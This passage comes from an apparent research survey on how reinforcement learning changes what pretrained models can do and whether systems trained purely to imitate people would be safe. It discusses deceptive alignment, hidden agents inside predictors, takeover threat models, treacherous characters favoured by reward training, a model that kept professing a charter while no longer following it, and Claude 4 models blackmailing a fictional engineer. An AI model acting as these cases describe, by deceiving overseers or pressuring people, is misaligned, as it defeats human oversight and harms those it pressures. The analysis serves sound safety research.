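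Later training does more harm when it contradicts the documents. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of their 8,192 ambiguous assignments, or 2%, with cases in which the dispatcher chose the cheapest crew over the one the charter required. The model trained on 190 million tokens about the charter then followed it 13% of the time, down from 90%. In conversation, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change. This fits the view Anthropic's interpretability team expressed in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly.

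RL weakened the effect even without contradictory examples. In another open model, training on documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous assignments, but by only 8 points after RL on the same kind of task. Baines and colleagues ran most of these conditions only once, so the exact figures are uncertain. When they let the model reason before answering, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

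## How much does reward training add to what prediction has taught?

Suppose a base model solves a hard mathematics problem in 1% of its attempts, and after RL it succeeds half the time. RL has made the model much more useful, but it may only have brought out an ability the model had already acquired by predicting text. If the base model could never have written a correct solution, RL would have created a new ability. The difference matters because designers may be able to bring out an existing ability without reward.

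### What a base model can already reach

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts at each problem has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. A low k shows how reliable the model is, and a high k gives a better idea of what it can do at all.

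Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to open models before and after RL with automatically checked answers. The RL-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a training run the researchers did themselves, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. They concluded that this kind of RL makes a model find good answers more efficiently but doesn't enable it to solve problems the base model can't.

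With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics questions, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of them. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts.

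### Better answers without training

If RL mainly makes good answers more likely, a different way of sampling from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) introduced power sampling, which raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

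Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it acts on one token at a time. Suppose a model begins a solution with "First" 40% of the time and always continues it the same way. The other 60% of the time, it begins with "Let" and then splits equally between two continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 30%. At a temperature of 0.25, the model begins with "First" 16% of the time. With power sampling, it does so 61% of the time, because "First" leads to the most likely answer.

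No program could list every possible answer and calculate these probabilities exactly, so Karan and Du approximate them:

1. The base model writes 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program divides the new version's probability by the old one's, raises the result to the fourth power, and corrects for how easily the model could have proposed each version. If the final number is at least 1, the program keeps the new version. Otherwise, the number is the probability of keeping it.
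4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another 192 tokens, and the cycle repeats until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

If a rewrite is half as likely as the old version and the correction makes no difference, the program keeps it one time in 16. The method involves no training and never changes the weights. It needs no verifier because the program compares only the base model's probabilities. It works to the extent that correct solutions are more likely, as a whole, than incorrect ones.

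Karan and Du compared power sampling with the RL algorithm GRPO on tests of competition mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science (GPQA). These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

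Most of the improvement came from the low temperature alone. A general-purpose Qwen model showed a similar pattern, with RL scoring higher on mathematics and science and power sampling scoring higher on programming. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, scored 73.2% on programming with power sampling and 13.4% after RL. That gap overstates power sampling's advantage, because the RL run had made the model worse at programming and the model had already been through instruction training. Power sampling also kept the base model's variety, matching the base model's success rate over many attempts on MATH500. It generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

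The method does less well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent gain on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. For one model, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. On MATH500, the method raised the scores of three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points over ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6, but RL still scored about 10 points higher than the method.

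### A few words that change the answer

Two studies from October 2026 looked for the parts of a response where RL makes a difference. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first two tokens of each response and let the base model write the rest. Olmo-3-7B, an open model, scored 42% on MATH500 by itself and 78% when its responses began with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay". Its RL-trained version scored 75%. Starting responses with "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B's score from 72% to 87%.

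Wang and colleagues found these openings by listing ones the base model was already likely to write and choosing the one whose sampled answers agreed with each other most often. They didn't need to know which answers were correct. RL made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's opening from 14% to 65%. After the first two tokens, the base and RL-trained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text.

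The word "okay" helps because of how the training data used it. It opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's midtraining data. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and retrained the model. Responses that began with "Chicken" were then right 37.2% of the time, up from 2.4%. Without the edit, the same opening led the model to answer one problem by inventing another about chicken nuggets. The model had learned to reason from its training text, and the opening word determined whether it did so. But other models write synthetic examples, and if those models were trained with reward, some of the base model's ability came indirectly from reward too.

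Zhang and colleagues found that the opening mattered less. They ran a base model and its RL-trained version on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the response, but wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, a program inserted the RL model's choice. Inserting only about 4% of the tokens this way raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the RL model's 19.3%. When the response started with "Alright" and the base model wrote the rest, accuracy rose to 13.2%, which is about a third of the improvement from RL. The studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues allowed responses almost four times as long, so the importance of the opening may depend on the setting.

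When the program inserted the base model's most probable token at the points of disagreement, accuracy reached only 14.7%, so most of the gain depended on the RL model's choice of tokens. Those choices had more influence than the 4% figure suggests, because each inserted token affects everything written after it. The combined responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's. They were also more varied than the RL model's, and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the RL model. But the method has to consult the RL model at every step, so it can show where RL contributes but cannot replace it.

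### Can longer reward training go further?

ProRL (2025) argued that RL, if continued for long enough, can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even over many attempts. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how NVIDIA trained a model with 1.5 billion weights in this way, for about 16,000 GPU-hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The researchers periodically reset the starting point for the drift penalty to a recent version of the model so that the model could keep changing. Single-attempt scores improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles, but these scores can't show whether the base model could have solved the same problems with more attempts.

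A model may learn to solve new problems even when its overall pass@k falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. RL made some of them solvable, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to continued training on problems the model already solves some of the time. RL often makes eight attempts at each problem. A model that succeeds once in eight attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can make the model's answers less varied. Between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers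 trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

A lucky success can look like a new ability in these comparisons. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 23% chance of solving it within 256 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) corrects for this by taking an RL model's score on problems its starting model failed and subtracting the starting model's score on problems the RL model failed. Across 20 released RL models, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of mathematics and physics problems. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often.

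The 20 included a later version of ProRL. On physics, when limited to about 8,000 tokens, as it was in training, its whole gain came from finishing its answers more often. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, and 3.5% of these successes held up on closer examination. These models all started from ones that already reasoned at length, so RL may have had less to add.

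The clearest evidence that RL can create an ability comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a network from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, such as by replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". It then had to reduce long strings to a single letter. The harder strings took more steps than fit within its 256-token limit. Even with 1,024 attempts, the original network solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels.

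RL rewarded only a correctly formatted answer with the right final letter. The network learned to combine steps, replacing "bae" directly with "a", and could then solve the hardest problems within 16 attempts. Imitating only successful attempts worked faster at first but then levelled off, because some of them contained invalid shortcuts, which the network also copied. RL also made patterns common in failed attempts less likely. The result was similar for Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

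RL may therefore add most where the starting model has the necessary skills but has rarely combined them. *AuXSpec* (2026) applied RL to a model already fine-tuned to write formal specifications of what programs should do. Given 256 attempts at each of 300 test problems, the model after RL solved 33 that it had not solved before and failed on one that it had. The order of training can matter too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying RL directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas applying it after supervised fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

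### Copying worked solutions

Designers can also show a model how to reason. In 2025, two projects called s1 and LIMO fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about a thousand carefully chosen solutions, and its scores on competition mathematics rose sharply. A thousand solutions can't contain much of the mathematics the model needed, so it probably learned from them how to use what it already knew, by working at length and checking its steps. But the solutions in s1 came from one of Google's Gemini reasoning models, so the data still depended on reward-based training.

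Copying a reward-trained model on a larger scale can help a smaller model solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained to reproduce long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with RL. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions consistently solved more problems than the base model, however many attempts each had.

A model trained to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's solutions is indirectly influenced by reward, because RL shaped those solutions, including any bad habits that DeepSeek-R1's reward encouraged. But not all of the model's gains come from reward, since DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and had learned a great deal from text before its own RL.

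### Counting the contribution in bits

These experiments start from models that can already write fluent mathematics. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, starts instead from a network with random weights. Byrnes invented figures for the chance that a model gives a correct proof when asked for a difficult one. One way to compare the stages of training is in bits, where each bit is a doubling of that chance.

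| Stage completed | Chance of a correct proof | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 10⁻⁵⁰ | – |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| RL from human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| RL with automatically checked answers | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, which is about 156 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 10⁴⁷). The two kinds of RL together multiply it by 300, which is about 8 bits, or 5% of the total. Byrnes uses the example to support the view that today's language models get their competence mainly by imitating people, and that this makes them safer. Byrnes makes clear that the figures are guesses, and a different starting point would change the proportions. Most strings of tokens aren't sentences, so many of pretraining's bits go towards writing intelligibly. If the comparison began with a model that wrote fluent but aimless mathematics and found the proof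 with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, pretraining would add only 23 bits.

Bits also differ in practical value. The last 8 reduce the expected number of attempts from 1,000 to about 3, which turns a useless model into a fairly useful one for someone who cannot check a proof. A few bits can also change what a system pursues. Raising the probability of a malicious persona from 1% to 50% takes fewer than 6 bits.

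The biggest omission concerns long tasks. Suppose a base model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task. It succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 37% of the time. That is a gain of 14 bits, even though the base model could already do each step. On a 1,000-step task, the same improvement in accuracy would be a gain of 138 bits. Pretraining would also contribute more bits on the longer task, so RL's share of the total might not rise, but in practice only the model with RL could complete the 100-step task.

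Pass@k also becomes harder to interpret on long tasks. In the 100-step example, the base model would have less than a 3% chance of success even with 1,024 attempts, so success after reward training would probably be counted as a new ability. Greater reliability at each step can therefore create a new ability to finish the task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* likewise holds that more RL lets a model do some tasks it couldn't do before with any amount of computation at run time, but warns that there is little data on how RL scales.

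### Today's leading models

Most of these experiments use small models, and the leading models of 2026 have had far more RL. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes RL as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants. Anthropic and OpenAI have published how their models' pretraining loss has fallen over time, but pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, so it can't show how much RL adds.

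The coding company Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it used 20 times as much RL as for its previous model, starting from the same pretrained model. Training after pretraining took more computation than pretraining itself, and performance kept improving, most of all on difficult tasks. This weakens the case for treating RL as a small final adjustment. However, computation is a poor measure of how much a model changes because, as Byrnes points out, RL uses much of it to generate attempts.

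Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to reasoning models and RL. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's models sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and suggests that large-scale RL may explain both. The timing fits that explanation, but other things changed in those years, including the use of coding agents in AI development.

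Comparing leading models with their own base models over many attempts would be more informative, but developers generally keep those base models private. Even that comparison wouldn't fully separate what RL contributes from what pretraining contributes. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports that, for Cursor's next model, lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of the RL that followed, so part of what RL achieves depends on how well the model has already learned to predict.

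## Would a system trained only to imitate people be safe?

A perfect imitation of an ordinary person would be about as safe as that person. Some researchers conclude that imitation is one of the safest ways to build a capable system, while others think a powerful enough imitator could develop dangerous goals of its own. Most of the dispute concerns an ideal imitator, which predicts people's actions extremely well and has had no other training. Today's language models differ from this ideal because they make mistakes people wouldn't, learn from fiction as well as real conduct, and then go through reward training.

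### The case for safety

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. Their argument has four steps:

1. An advanced system trained to imitate people will do it well, so its behaviour will be hard to tell from a person's.
2. No person has ever gained total control over humanity.
3. Very few people who had such control would accept human extinction.
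4. A system that took control and then caused or allowed extinction would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and easy to tell from a person. An advanced imitator is unlikely to fail so badly.

In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one commenter objected to the second step, arguing that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we can learn little from history about what people would do with that power. Another commenter replied that someone with $10 million has little reason to take big risks to reach $10 trillion, and that people usually gain power gradually. The first commenter was unconvinced, and said they would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without others' broad consent, provided they could get it and spend it.

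The objection matters most if the imitator has more power than the people it copies. An imitator with ordinary human abilities would fail to take over the world for the same reasons people do. But designers could run a million copies of it at high speed, and nobody in the training data has been in that position. The third step would still offer some protection, since even dictators usually want people to rule. The argument therefore gives us more reason to think an imitator wouldn't cause human extinction than to think it wouldn't become a tyrant.

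Safety also depends on whom the system imitates, because a faithful imitator copies harmful behavior too. Suppose one in 10,000 of the kitchen robot's demonstrators would tamper with the water if nobody was watching. A robot that samples faithfully from all of them will tamper about 100 times in a million unobserved trips. Lowering the sampling temperature would suppress rare faults like this one, but not faults that most people share. In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, an online post about the same idea, one contributor worries that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, in which case imitations of them wouldn't be either.

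### Could an agent form inside the predictor?

Cohen and Hutter answer six arguments that a system trained only to imitate people would still be dangerous. In three of them, the danger is that a goal-directed process could form inside the system and take over.

The oldest argument that it would be unsafe comes from *Dreams of Friendliness* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which is about "oracles", superintelligent systems that only answer questions. Yudkowsky argued that an oracle would need goals to decide how to think, contrary to what some people had suggested, since it has to plan what to learn, choose among possible answers and improve its own code. Cohen and Hutter apply this to imitators. To predict what a person carrying water will do next, a system may have to choose whether to attend to a chair or the cup. Those choices serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with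 control over humanity and its resources, so whatever part of the system makes the choices would try to gain that control.

Cohen and Hutter first point out that making one accurate prediction is a very short-term goal. Their main reply is that the attention-directing part would have no reason to look for ways to influence the world. To choose between actions, it needs a model of their consequences, and two models fit its experience. In the simpler one, its choices affect only the current computation, which ends when the prediction comes out. In the other, they also change the state of a computer on Earth, and so could affect the outside world. Because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no visible effect outside until it finishes, the attention-directing part has never seen evidence for the more complicated model.

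Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a system must understand Earth, including the computer it runs on, to predict people, this knowledge covers only what the system actually does. To choose an action, an agent must also predict what would happen if it did something else, which requires an extra component linking each possible choice to the state of its computer.

This answer works well for a system that makes each prediction in one self-contained calculation. It is weaker for a system that can search the web or save notes before it commits to a prediction, because its choices about what to look at have visible effects outside the calculation. Yudkowsky's oracle, which gathers information and rewrites its own code, is more like the second kind of system. The original argument may therefore be right about oracles without applying to simple imitators.

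Cohen and Hutter attribute a shorter argument to a 2023 post by Yudkowsky. It holds that a system that can simulate people working out how to achieve their goals must have that ability itself, and that using the ability would reveal that controlling people is the best way to achieve most goals. They reply that a planning routine needs to be given a goal, a list of available actions and a model of their effects. Even if it works out which emails would get a computer factory built, the factory won't be built unless something sends them. They add that the system needs to plan only as well as people do in order to predict them, and people often plan lazily. Their reply rebuts the claim that planning ability alone is dangerous. But when a program carries out the system's output, as it does for the kitchen robot, the danger depends on whose plan the system is imitating.

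The third argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another goal later. Evan Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument for imitators, training might produce a network that contains an agent with its own goal. The agent knows that inaccurate predictions in training will change its weights, and that its output will affect the world after training. It therefore imitates people accurately until training ends. The argument's strongest premise is that this network would fit the training data just as well as an honest imitator, so the two couldn't be told apart by their training loss.

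Cohen and Hutter first note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples come from RL, not imitation. They then make two objections:

- **The agent wouldn't need these beliefs.** If it arose because it helps to predict people, it has to understand only the calculation it influences. The belief that it will still exist after the next change to the weights would not improve its predictions.
- **Training would wear the agent away.** To imitate well, the network must have a part that works out what a person would do. During training, the agent's only job is to approve that part's answer every time, and Cohen and Hutter remark that "a rock could do that". Training should replace the agent with a fixed "yes" or reuse its weights for something that improves predictions. The agent can't prevent this, because its only choice is whether to approve the answer, while each update changes many weights in many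 different directions.

The first objection is weaker for language models, whose training text includes a great deal about how developers train and release language models. They therefore have the information the agent would need, even if prediction gives them little reason to act on it. Cohen and Hutter don't consider the second objection conclusive, partly because it depends on the design of the network. It also depends on how reliably training removes something that does no measurable harm. In the research on emergent misalignment, bad behaviour learned from insecure code nearly disappeared after training on helpful conversations, but no agent there was trying to preserve it. Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen. Cohen and Hutter have not ruled it out, but they have shown that pure imitation gives much less reason to expect it than RL does.

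### Could it learn the wrong explanation of what people do?

An imitator could also fail by finding an explanation that fits people's recorded actions but leads it to act differently from them later. In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, Krueger (2019) reasons that people plan, so a system that imitates their decisions should learn something close to their planning process. It probably won't learn that process exactly, and the error could be dangerous. For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead or want only a limited amount of something, while the system learns to plan without these limits.

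Suppose every kitchen recording lasts ten minutes, and the demonstrators never think more than a day ahead. A planner that looks one day ahead and one that looks ahead without limit might choose the same actions in every recording. Their losses would then be equal, and the planner without a limit might be simpler to describe. If that planner ran for a year, it could start stockpiling water and securing its power supply. The same problem arose in CoinRun, where two goals earned the same reward in training.

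Cohen and Hutter answer a more extreme version of the worry, in which the imitator learns to pursue goals optimally because "optimally" is a simpler idea than "as a person would". They doubt that a system could be clever enough to take over the world but unable to tell human planning from perfect planning. Even people who put enormous effort into something, such as making ever smaller computer chips, don't first take over the world to be sure of success. An explanation in which people plan perfectly in a few situations and act like people in the rest would also be more complicated than one in which they always act like people. If a small correction would make an explanation fit the data better, an advanced learner should make it.

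This defeats the extreme version, provided the training data covers a wide range of human behaviour. It doesn't fully answer Krueger, whose imitator gets a limit slightly wrong where the data doesn't reveal it. Krueger acknowledges that such errors may be fairly harmless, that designers could choose a kind of model less likely to plan, and that the importance of the problem is very uncertain. In one of the few relevant experiments, the chess network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations made the opposite error. It planned too little and sometimes failed to finish games it was winning.

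Paul Christiano made a stranger argument in 2016, about a predictor that seriously considers many possible explanations of its data. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct it, one explanation is that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data, hoping that some predictor is trying to explain exactly those observations. After many accurate broadcasts, they would send a false one at a crucial moment to get people to build an AI that serves them. The argument's strongest premise is that "intelligent beings pursuing their interests" is a simple idea, and predictors favour simple explanations.

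Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to choose our world from all the worlds worth influencing, and then choose where in it the data comes from. An explanation without the beings has to specify the same things, so adding the beings only makes it longer. In the standard mathematical treatment, each extra bit needed to describe an explanation halves its starting probability. If describing the beings and their scheme takes 20 extra bits, that explanation starts out about a million times less likely.

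Cohen and Hutter have not calculated the actual number of bits, and their discussions with Christiano have not settled the matter. In the later debate *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant says the argument works only if understanding a predictor well enough to control it takes less power than using it. Another replies that gaps like this are common, because the same problem usually has both efficient and inefficient solutions. Christiano thought the argument was only possibly correct for the systems people will build.

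The sixth argument is implicit in a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. In it, a system that imitates human writing comes to treat its own recent output as the origin story of a superintelligent AI, and continues it by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this would happen unless someone deliberately set it up. Even then, the system would be imitating a human author, who could describe a takeover but couldn't write a plan that would work.

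Their reply is convincing about a complete takeover but not about smaller harms, because human authors know how to write a blackmail note. When Claude 4 models blackmailed a fictional engineer, Anthropic attributed it to the models treating the scenario as the start of a dramatic story. The episode also weakens the second step of Cohen and Hutter's argument when they apply it to language models. Although no real person has ever taken over the world, these models also learn from fiction, in which many characters have.

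### An imitator that asks for help

An imitator is most likely to go wrong when it doesn't know what the person would do. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks the person to act in those cases. Earlier theory, including the theory behind DAgger, assumed that the learner could start again after each attempt. The paper's results also apply when the learner can't start again, such as when a robot breaks its only cup.

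The imitator starts with a list of policies that the person might be following and a probability for each. It updates these probabilities whenever the person acts. At each step:

1. It ranks the policies by probability and keeps only the plausible ones. A policy is plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and every policy ranked above it. The designers choose α, which is a small number.
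2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives, and takes the action with that probability.
3. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, the imitator asks the person to act instead.

Suppose there are two plausible policies for the person being imitated. Under one, the person brings water 70% of the time and tea 30%. Under the other, the person brings water 40% of the time and tea 60%. The imitator uses the lower probability for each action, so it brings water 40% of the time and tea 30%, and it asks for help the other 30%. As long as the person's true policy is among the plausible ones, the imitator will never take an action that the person would never take, because the lowest probability for that action is 0.

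If w is the probability that the imitator first gives to the true policy, Cohen and colleagues prove the following:

- The true policy always remains plausible with probability at least 1 − α/w. For w = 1% and α = 0.01%, this is 99%.
- While it does, the imitator's own choices become more and more like the person's.
- If q is the chance of asking for help at a given step, the expected total of q³ over all time is at most A × (24/w + 12) / α³, where A is the number of possible actions. Because this total is finite, requests for help must become rarer, though they may never stop completely.
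- An event that is extremely unlikely when the person acts is also unlikely when the imitator acts, as long as the true policy remains plausible.

The numerical limits are very loose. With ten possible actions and the values above, the third limit is about 2.4 × 10¹⁶. For a 100-step task, the last guarantee constrains only events with a probability below about 1 in 10 to the power of 2.7 million. The guarantee for actions the person would never take is much more useful.

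In a small test, the imitator did far better than these limits require. It had to learn how a travel agent picks restaurants for three demanding clients, who would leave if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. It considered about half a million possible policies. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Only about three-eighths of the steps called for a recommendation, so the travel agent had to make about 4% of the recommendations.

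The theory assumes the person's true policy is on the imitator's list, an assumption Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic. The designers also have to estimate w to choose α, and there is no general way to do that. The last guarantee requires that the world respond the same way whether the person or the imitator acts. The person must also remain available to help. The theory doesn't make the person's own behaviour safe, so the imitator may poison the water if the person would.

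### What happens when reward is added

Developers often train an imitator further with RL and penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can fail even if the demonstrators were completely trustworthy. In an unfamiliar situation, an ordinary imitator has too little information to rule out everything a person would never do, so it gives some of those actions a small probability. RL can then turn one of them into the system's normal behaviour.

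Suppose an imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 20,000 to a teacher going silent for the rest of a lesson. A system that always goes silent has a KL divergence from the imitator of log 20,000, or about 9.9. Most of that divergence comes from the first few silent turns. After those, the imitator predicts more silence, so staying silent adds very little.

Cohen and colleagues prove a general version for an ideal imitator that considers every possible program. Whenever something simple happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward while staying fairly close to the imitator. How far the policy may drift from the imitator depends on how much code it takes to describe the event, the reward and one other number, but not directly on the amount of training data. More data makes simple new events rarer, but so slowly that the allowed drift barely increases.

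They also tested the idea on Mixtral, an open-weight language model. One copy played a student, and they used RL to train a system based on another copy to play the teacher. The teacher earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total KL limit of 20 for the conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. With a limit of 10, the teacher did this only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared the conversations, it preferred the original model to the trained one 89% of the time with the limit of 20 and 85% with the limit of 10.

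The experiment shows that RL can make a system routinely do things an imitator would be very unlikely to do. Empty replies were no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total limit on drift from the imitator, so a small average drift per word is not much reassurance. However, a silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the experiment used an old model and a crude reward. It also didn't test the theory's claim that the policies with the highest reward tend to be simple.

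Cohen and colleagues propose limiting drift from the cautious imitator instead. If the person's true policy is among the plausible ones, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any system within a KL limit of the imitator is therefore also within that limit of the person, and can't do anything the person would never do. The system would have to ask for help when no action was allowed. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version for language models.

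### Why current models seem benign

Byrnes agrees with Cohen and Hutter that imitation is fairly safe, but expects imitation's influence to fade. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that text prediction turns observations directly into behaviour. A person who sees someone queue for ice cream learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they want ice cream or want to fit in. A base model that reads about people queuing will write about queuing in similar contexts without wanting anything, and it copies kind behaviour without a hidden reason to be kind.

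Byrnes notes that real models imitate human conduct imperfectly. Much of their training text is fiction or raw data, and they don't always respond to new situations as people would. Examples include jailbreaks and the death threats made by an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Small errors can also compound when a model acts for a long time.

The larger concern is that later training may favor treacherous characters. Suppose a base model has 50 kind characters for every one who is kind only until betrayal would benefit them. Training the model to be nice removes rude and incoherent characters but leaves that ratio at 50 to 1, because the two kinds of character behave identically in training. RL on difficult tasks then rewards success. If the treacherous character succeeds twice as often, perhaps by cheating, and each round of training doubles its relative weight, the ratio is 50 to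 64 after six rounds. These numbers are invented, and the real effect depends on how often cheating works. Byrnes expects better training tasks to reduce the damage but isn't sure they could eliminate it.

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) extends this to artificial superintelligence (ASI). An AI can achieve impressive things by imitating skilled people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. Byrnes expects the search to be ruthless by default because it uses any means that work. Imitation is not ruthless by default, but Byrnes thinks it can't take a system far beyond what people already know.

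Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for thousands of years and asks whether they would invent whole new sciences. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would build up. Byrnes argues that this choice has to depend on whether the ideas achieve something, which amounts to an objective. As the models kept learning from that objective, the influence of the original human text would fade.

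Several commenters on the essay disagreed:

- **People could invent new sciences in the box, so a good enough imitation of people could too.** It might also copy the social instincts that stop most people from being ruthless. Byrnes replies that language models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the process of learning itself, at least not well enough to invent a new field.
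- **Developers could keep training the model's character as it learns.** One commenter gives this a better than even chance of producing "nice AIs", and adds that people also interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have. Byrnes doubts that kindness would survive unlimited learning from an objective.
- **There may be other ways to learn.** People often change their minds after a surprise, for example, which doesn't look like either imitation or the pursuit of a goal.

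Leading language models have since solved major open problems in mathematics, so the systems Byrnes was writing about can go further beyond human knowledge than the essay might suggest. But those models have had a great deal of reward training, so their success doesn't show that imitation alone could have produced it. It also doesn't show that their good behaviour would survive centuries of learning on their own. Continued character training could help only if it can distinguish a kind character from one that is pretending, since rewarding kind behaviour alone would not favour either one.

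## Can a system learn from its own actions without being rewarded?

An imitator learns what people did, but not what would have happened if they had done something else. A system that acts, such as the kitchen robot trying out different movements, can find this out and learn from the results even if nobody scores them. Most of these methods train a policy to predict which action came before a given outcome. Designers then give the policy the outcome they want as an input. Some of the methods use no score at all, while others that researchers describe as "reward-free" still use one in another form.

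### Treating a miss as a success at something else

Suppose the robot tries to take the cup to the table but ends up at the sink. It has failed to reach the table, but it has given a correct demonstration of how to reach the sink. Relabelling replaces the goal the robot was given with the place it actually reached. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, built a complete training method on this idea, called goal-conditioned supervised learning. The policy takes a goal as an input, along with the current situation, and training repeats four steps:

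1. The program picks a goal, and the current policy tries to reach it in a fixed number of steps.
2. The program relabels the attempt. For any two moments, it treats the action at the earlier one as the right way to get from there to the later situation in the time between them.
3. It adds these examples to the ones from all previous attempts.
4. It trains the policy on the whole collection by behavioural cloning.

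An attempt that passes through 100 situations provides 4,950 examples, one for each pair of situations. The method needs no human demonstrations, and the program never calculates a reward.

Ghosh and colleagues still call it an RL algorithm, because it indirectly raises J, the average score that RL tries to maximise, which here is the probability that the policy ends at the requested goal. They prove that

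J ≥ cloning objective − 4T(T − 1)α² + a constant

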